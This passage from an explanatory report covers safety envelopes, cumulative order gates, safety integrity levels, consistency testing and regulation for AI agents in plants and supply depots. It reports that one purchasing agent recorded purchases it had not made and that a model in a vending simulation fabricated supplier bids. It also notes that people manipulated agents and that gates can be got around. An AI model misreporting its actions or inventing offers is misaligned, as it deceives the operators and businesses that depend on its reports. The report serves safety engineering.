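Some of these failures have become rarer. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs and so has an interest in the answer, said in June 2026 that a person probably couldn't run the office vending machine much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which quotes him, also describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to mislead a newer purchasing agent. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before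 the event.

Andon Labs' larger businesses have had trouble ordering the right quantities. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company's café agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Its San Francisco store had lost around $13,000 when Accounting Today published *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

Higher profits can also come from worse conduct. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, turning $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), the model fabricated supplier bids in Andon Labs' simulation. A company could prevent this by letting the model mention a rival offer only if it is on file.

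### Ten orders and a full cold store

Suppose a medicine depot has a cold store with 200 pallet places, 140 of them full. A gate blocks any order of more than 10 pallets. Over three days, the model places ten orders of 9 pallets each, for ten different medicines, and all arrive on Monday. Each order passes the gate, but together they bring the total to 230 pallets. Even if the depot ships 20 before Monday, 10 pallets won't fit in the cold store and will spoil on a warm loading dock.

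The cumulative limit that prevents this is

stock + goods on order + new order ≤ 200

Six orders bring the total to 140 + 54 = 194. A seventh would make it 203, so the gate blocks it. Splitting a large order into small ones doesn't get around the limit. As with chemical doses, the gate must read the totals from records the model can't change.

Suppose a storm closes the port and delays those 54 pallets by two weeks. An outbreak begins, and the hospitals need 10 more pallets of a vaccine by the next day. A local supplier has them. The gate calculates 140 + 54 + 10 = 204 and blocks the order, although 60 places in the cold store are empty. Patients would go without the vaccine because of pallets that are still on a ship. Long and colleagues warn more generally that a tight cap can block both a panic and the response to a real shock.

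Calculating the total separately for each delivery date would fix this case, because only 150 places would be in use the next day, but it wouldn't help if the store really were full. The depot could therefore reserve 10 places for essential medicines and let only the duty pharmacist and the conventional reorder program use those places. This would lower the model's limit to 190, so it would have to stop after five orders, which is a minor restriction.

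A claim of an emergency must not give the model access to the reserve, because persuasive people can talk a model into a bad decision, as the *Wall Street Journal* staff did to get their PlayStation.

### The five limits

This envelope covers ordering and delivery for the depot. The vehicles inside it keep their own speed and separation limits. The numbers are illustrative.

| Limit on | Illustrative limit | Fallback | What can still go wrong |
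|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Tested model version, weekly demand within 50 percent of the forecast, main port and roads open | The model only advises, and the reorder program places the orders | A supplier fails before anyone reports it |
| Plant states (here, stocks and commitments) | At least 5 days' supply of each essential medicine; at most 190 pallets in the cold store and on order | The reorder program buys from a backup supplier | The backup supplier has run out too |
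| Actions | Up to 10 pallets an order and $100,000 of commitments in any 7 days; standard purchase orders to approved suppliers | The gate refuses, and the reorder program's quantity stands | The model buys the wrong medicine within the limits |
| Authority | The model places standard orders alone; a pharmacist approves substitutes, new suppliers and any cut in a clinic's delivery | The request expires, and the existing delivery schedule continues | The pharmacist approves a bad substitute |
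| Evidence | Stock from scans and counts, orders from suppliers' confirmations, nothing from the model's own notes | The order waits, and staff count essential medicines within 4 hours | A scanned pallet contains spoiled goods |

The reorder program can be very simple. Deb and Krishnan give the standard formula for its target:

target = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is the average weekly demand, L the delivery time in weeks, σ the usual variation in weekly demand, and z a safety factor. For a medicine that sells 20 pallets a week, give or take 5, with a three-week delivery time and z = 2, the target is 60 + 17 = 77 pallets. The program orders the difference between this target and the pallets already in stock or on the way, so it avoids the mistake that brought in 240 pallets.

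In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), one version of the agent instead receives such a rule's recommendation and may override it. The prompt describes the rule's assumptions, including steady demand and on-time delivery, so that the model can judge when to depart from it. This is a sensible use of a language model, which can read about a port strike before it affects sales. In an envelope, though, the model should be able to override the rule only within the limits on actions.

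The idea of an ODD carries over to ordering almost unchanged, because port closures and supplier suspensions are facts that someone can look up. The parts of a shield that count things or enforce a sequence also carry over, since a gate can add up commitments exactly and refuse a payment until the supplier has confirmed the order. The part that predicts consequences does not carry over, because a demand forecast can be badly wrong even when nobody has made a mistake.

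The depot can keep the independent fallback and the early switch from Simplex, but not the proof of safety. If the backup supplier needs three days to deliver and the depot checks its stock once a day, the reorder program has to take over while at least four days' supply is left. The limit of five days adds a day's margin. This resembles the yard vehicle's stopping distance, but delivery time is less certain because it depends on the supplier keeping its promise. If the supplier's truck is two days late, the clinic may run out, so the depot should keep its own reserve of the few medicines that patients can't go without.

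## What would show that an envelope holds

The envelopes for the grid, the waterworks and the medicine depot contain many numbers that a site may have to defend to a regulator or an insurer. To defend them, the site has to support three separate claims, which the table illustrates using the gas tank.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could be false for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are the right ones | Hazard analysis, measurements of the real plant, faults that staff provoke under supervision, an outside review | Corrosion has weakened the vessel, so it may burst at 8 bar, before the trip at 8.5 |
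| The mechanism enforces them | A proof or exhaustive test of the gate, attempts to get around it, tests with failed sensors and lost power | A maintenance tool can change the setpoint without going through the gate |
| The model is useful within them | A trial against the existing controls that counts refusals, unfinished tasks and operators' time | The conventional controller does the job equally well for less money |

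Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. TwinGridShield stopped every unsafe command in its main test, which supports the claim about enforcement, but it let some through when the line ratings in its data were wrong. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for a similar confusion, saying they often treat a system as safe if it does what people intended, even though the intention itself may lead to harm.

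Usefulness affects safety as well as commercial results, because staff will want to loosen a gate that refuses good work all day.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions, such as "close the gas inlet when the pressure reaches 8.5 bar", by safety integrity level (SIL). It uses one scale for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or all the time.

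| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 | Under 1 per 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 per million hours |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 per 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 per 100 million hours |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so installing a language model sold as "SIL 3" would not make a plant SIL 3.

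A model that controls a plant poorly can make it more dangerous without touching the safety system, because the safety system has to act more often. Suppose the tank's pressure reaches the trip point once every ten years, and the site will accept a burst vessel once in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail one time in 500, which is SIL 2. If a model starts moving the setpoint and the pressure reaches the trip point twice a year, the vessel would burst once in 250 years on average, even though the trip is as reliable as before. To get back to 5,000 years, the trip could fail only one time in 10,000.

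### Three million hours without a failure

A site might hope to show that the model itself is reliable enough. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

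For a system that runs continuously, the evidence is counted in operating hours instead of trials. To show that the system has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, the site needs 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years. SIL 1 takes 34 years, and SIL 3 about 3,400. A single failure raises the SIL 2 requirement from 3 million hours to 4.7 million.

Suppliers replace their models far sooner than that. A site that runs one version for a year without a dangerous failure can claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 2,920 hours, or one every four months. For ordinary process control, HSE lets operators claim a rate as low as one per 100,000 hours.

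A hundred sites could collect the 3 million hours in under three and a half years if they all ran the same version in the same way. Their failures would also have to be independent, but a storm or a bad software update can hit many sites at once.

Simulated hours are cheaper than real ones. A model that decides every five minutes would make 36 million decisions in 3 million hours. At one US cent each, those decisions would cost $360,000, which a large utility could afford. But this would be evidence about a simulated plant that has only the faults someone thought to include.

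Khlaaf has a more basic objection to failure rates for software. Hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of its design and will fail again whenever the same circumstances arise. For example, a dose gate that mishandles the change to winter time could work correctly all summer and then fail at every site on the same night, so counting failure-free hours is a poor way to find such a fault.

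IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers must develop and check software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), instead of relying on a measured failure rate. Its 2010 edition lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward.

### Moving the safety claim to a small component

An engineer can prove that the logic of the waterworks' dose gate never approves a dose that would break the 40 kg limit, whatever the model proposes. The computer running the gate can still fail, but manufacturers have failure statistics for hardware. The site can therefore establish a claim about the gate in weeks that would take centuries to establish for the model, and the claim still holds when the model is updated. The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex has the same advantage.

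Such a proof rests on assumptions, and beyond a certain point these are the bigger risk. Suppose the computer behind a grid operator's gate fails dangerously once in 20 million hours, within the SIL 3 range. Suppose also that staff enter a line rating wrongly once every five years, and one in ten of these mistakes leads to an overload. That makes one overload every 50 years, or 438,000 hours.

Wrong ratings then cause about 98 percent of the dangerous failures, and the gate and its data together perform no better than SIL 1. A colleague who caught half of the wrong ratings would cut dangerous failures nearly in half, while a more reliable computer would barely reduce them.

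A site can find out whether it has reached this point by listing the conditions the gate depends on, such as correct ratings, working sensors, no other route to the equipment, and a fallback that starts when needed, then checking its records for how often each has failed to hold. The place to start is any condition that nobody has ever checked.

### Average scores and consistency

The model still needs testing, because it determines how often the gate has to act. An average score is a poor guide, since two models that each read 97 percent of work orders correctly can fail in different ways. One might make its mistakes at random, while the other misreads every order that contains the word "except", as in "Isolate all pumps except pump 3". Asking again will usually correct the first model's mistake but never the second's.

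Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each was put to 18 models several times.

| Measure | The five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96 to 98 percent of questions |
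| Correct at least once in repeated tries | 100 percent of families |
| Correct every time, on every variant | 85.8 percent of families on average |

Among the weaker models, one solved nearly every family at least once but fewer than one in five consistently.

These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the team started from questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong. The test also used single questions without tools, so it gives only indirect evidence about an agent in a plant. The most useful finding for industry is that 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A site should be especially wary of a model that reads gauges from photographs or valves from scanned drawings.

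A site can build a similar test from its own records. It might take 100 real work orders and write three variants of each: one with a different tank, one with a different unit, and one with "do not" in front of the verb. The model then reads each of the four versions ten times, and an order passes only if all 40 answers are right.

That produces 4,000 answers but only 100 independent trials, since the versions and repeats of an order resemble each other. If every order passes, the site can claim that the model would fail this test on at most 3 percent of similar orders (3/100, not 3/4,000).

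### What to test again after a change

Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers keep specifications under version control and update them along with the model, its training data and the conditions it works in. The same should apply to test results, because each result describes the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and plant that was tested.

| What changed | What to test again | What usually still holds |
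|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full consistency test, behavior after a refusal, and any gate that uses the model as a judge | The physical limits and the proof of a gate that uses no model |
| Prompt | The same tests, including tasks that the new wording doesn't mention | The same |
| Tool | Every route from the tool to the equipment, and the worst that all permitted actions could do together | The physical limits |
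| Plant | Ratings, the plant model, the recoverable region and the fallback | Tests of how well the model reads text, if the documents haven't changed |

It is easy to underestimate the effect of changing a prompt, because anyone can edit a sentence in a minute. An instruction to "avoid unnecessary alarms" might reduce nuisance alarms but also make the model slower to report a failing pump. Sites should make one change at a time where they can, because otherwise they may not be able to tell what caused a new problem.

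A supplier could change a cloud model without telling the site. The contract should fix the version, and the site can check this by running a small set of familiar cases every night. If a change makes the model fail 5 percent of such cases, a set of 60 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one failure.

Before a new version gets any authority, it can run alongside the old one for a month while a person or a simulation judges its proposals. At one every five minutes, that gives 8,640 proposals. Even if none is dangerous and all count as independent, the new version could still make a dangerous proposal every ten days. That may be acceptable if a proven gate checks every proposal, but not if the model's own judgment is the protection.

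### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should prove safety properties instead of inferring them from tests. Their framework has three parts. For the waterworks, they might look like this:

1. The world model describes mathematically how flow, temperature and chlorine affect the water, including what nobody knows exactly.
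2. The specification states what is acceptable. It might require that the chance of falling below 1.0 log of inactivation in the next 24 hours be at most one in a million.
3. The verifier checks a proof that the proposed action or controller meets the specification in the world model, and rejects anything without a valid proof.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research program on these ideas, Ammann calls such proofs certificates. One example is the barrier certificate from the Simplex designs. An AI system can do the hard work of finding a certificate, and a small trusted program can check it. Ammann also suggests that a specification could limit the chance of harm relative to doing nothing. This suits a waterworks, where refusing every command is also dangerous.

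The real plant may differ from the world model, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. Ammann wants world models to cover uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability, so that a proof would have to hold for a range of possible plants. Monitors would also compare incoming measurements with the world model and raise an alarm if they didn't match. This works for errors that become visible before they do harm, but a power line with an overstated rating may behave normally until someone loads it fully.

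Critics may also doubt that anyone can write the specification. Ammann accepts that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specification and its assumptions, which people need to check carefully. The program is funding tools that look for edge cases and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected could agree on which risks are acceptable.

Industry is a relatively easy place to try this, because chlorine levels, line ratings and cold-store places are already expressed as numbers. A rule such as "do not act on an unreliable report" will be much harder to formalize.

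The verifier may not be able to prove properties of a large neural network. Ammann concedes this even for a network that controls a power grid, and a general-purpose language model would be harder still. Engineers could instead verify what the model produces, such as a schedule or a small controller, rather than the model itself. They could also certify the combined behavior of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, as in Simplex.

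This is the most convincing of the three replies, and it is getting stronger as AI improves at formal proofs. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the proof has to be finished before the plant needs the action, so a fallback must be ready in case it isn't.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

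The £59 million program belongs to ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, train specialized AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in physical industries. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for critical sectors.

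That November, ARIA canceled the plan to train specialized AI. The program moved £18 million from that work to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the program, explains that ordinary frontier models had improved so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, now the director, adds that international agreement on letting powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

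ARIA then dropped its planned second call for physical applications as well. As of December 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. The nine earlier projects may run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. In one of those under way, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The whole program ends in 2027.

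Starting with software makes sense because a program's code is already an exact description of much of what it will do, and a physical system such as a river has no equivalent. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a US military research program whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Plant operators may benefit indirectly. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Grid balancing and water treatment are still listed as possible later applications, and Ammann has left open the possibility of another call in 2027. Without another call, the program is unlikely to produce much new evidence about guarantees for physical plants.

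### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that helps with grid dispatch or water treatment could therefore fall under these rules. This category would not cover a model that orders stock for a medicine depot.

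The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July. The new wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimization or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

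The waterworks example shows how hard this line may be to draw. A supplier might say that a model for planning pump runs is meant to save electricity. But pumping too fast leaves the chlorine too little time to work, so a bad plan could make people ill. The site might answer that its gate would block such a plan, so the model's failure alone would endanger nobody. The wording doesn't make clear whether the gate should be considered when judging the danger from a model's failure.

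The EU's high-risk rules for AI in infrastructure apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management.

If a site turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the site can become its legal provider. The amended Act requires the original provider to share known limitations and failure modes, which would help greatly in writing an envelope. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate clause still requires the new provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance.

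The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the intended purpose, the known limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and to make human oversight possible. These requirements cover much of an envelope's content on conditions and some of its content on authority. The Act doesn't require an envelope as such, numerical limits on plant states and actions, or a fixed response at each boundary.

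NIST's profile for critical infrastructure builds on its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, organizations document what the system is for and show that it can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. An envelope would be a good way to do both, but an organization could also follow the framework with a much vaguer document.

ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440, a specification for AI in functional safety, to follow their 2024 report, TR 5469. That report classifies uses of AI partly by role, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI separated well enough that it can't affect one. A language model behind an independent trip system would ideally belong at the separated end. A site has to follow such documents only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

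IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring an envelope, because it requires a written specification of each safety function, including the conditions in which it must work. This would cover a gate that a site relies on for safety, but not everything the model may do behind that gate. The US chemical safety rule already requires sites to document the plant's operating limits and review changes, and it applies whether a person or a model moves the setpoint.
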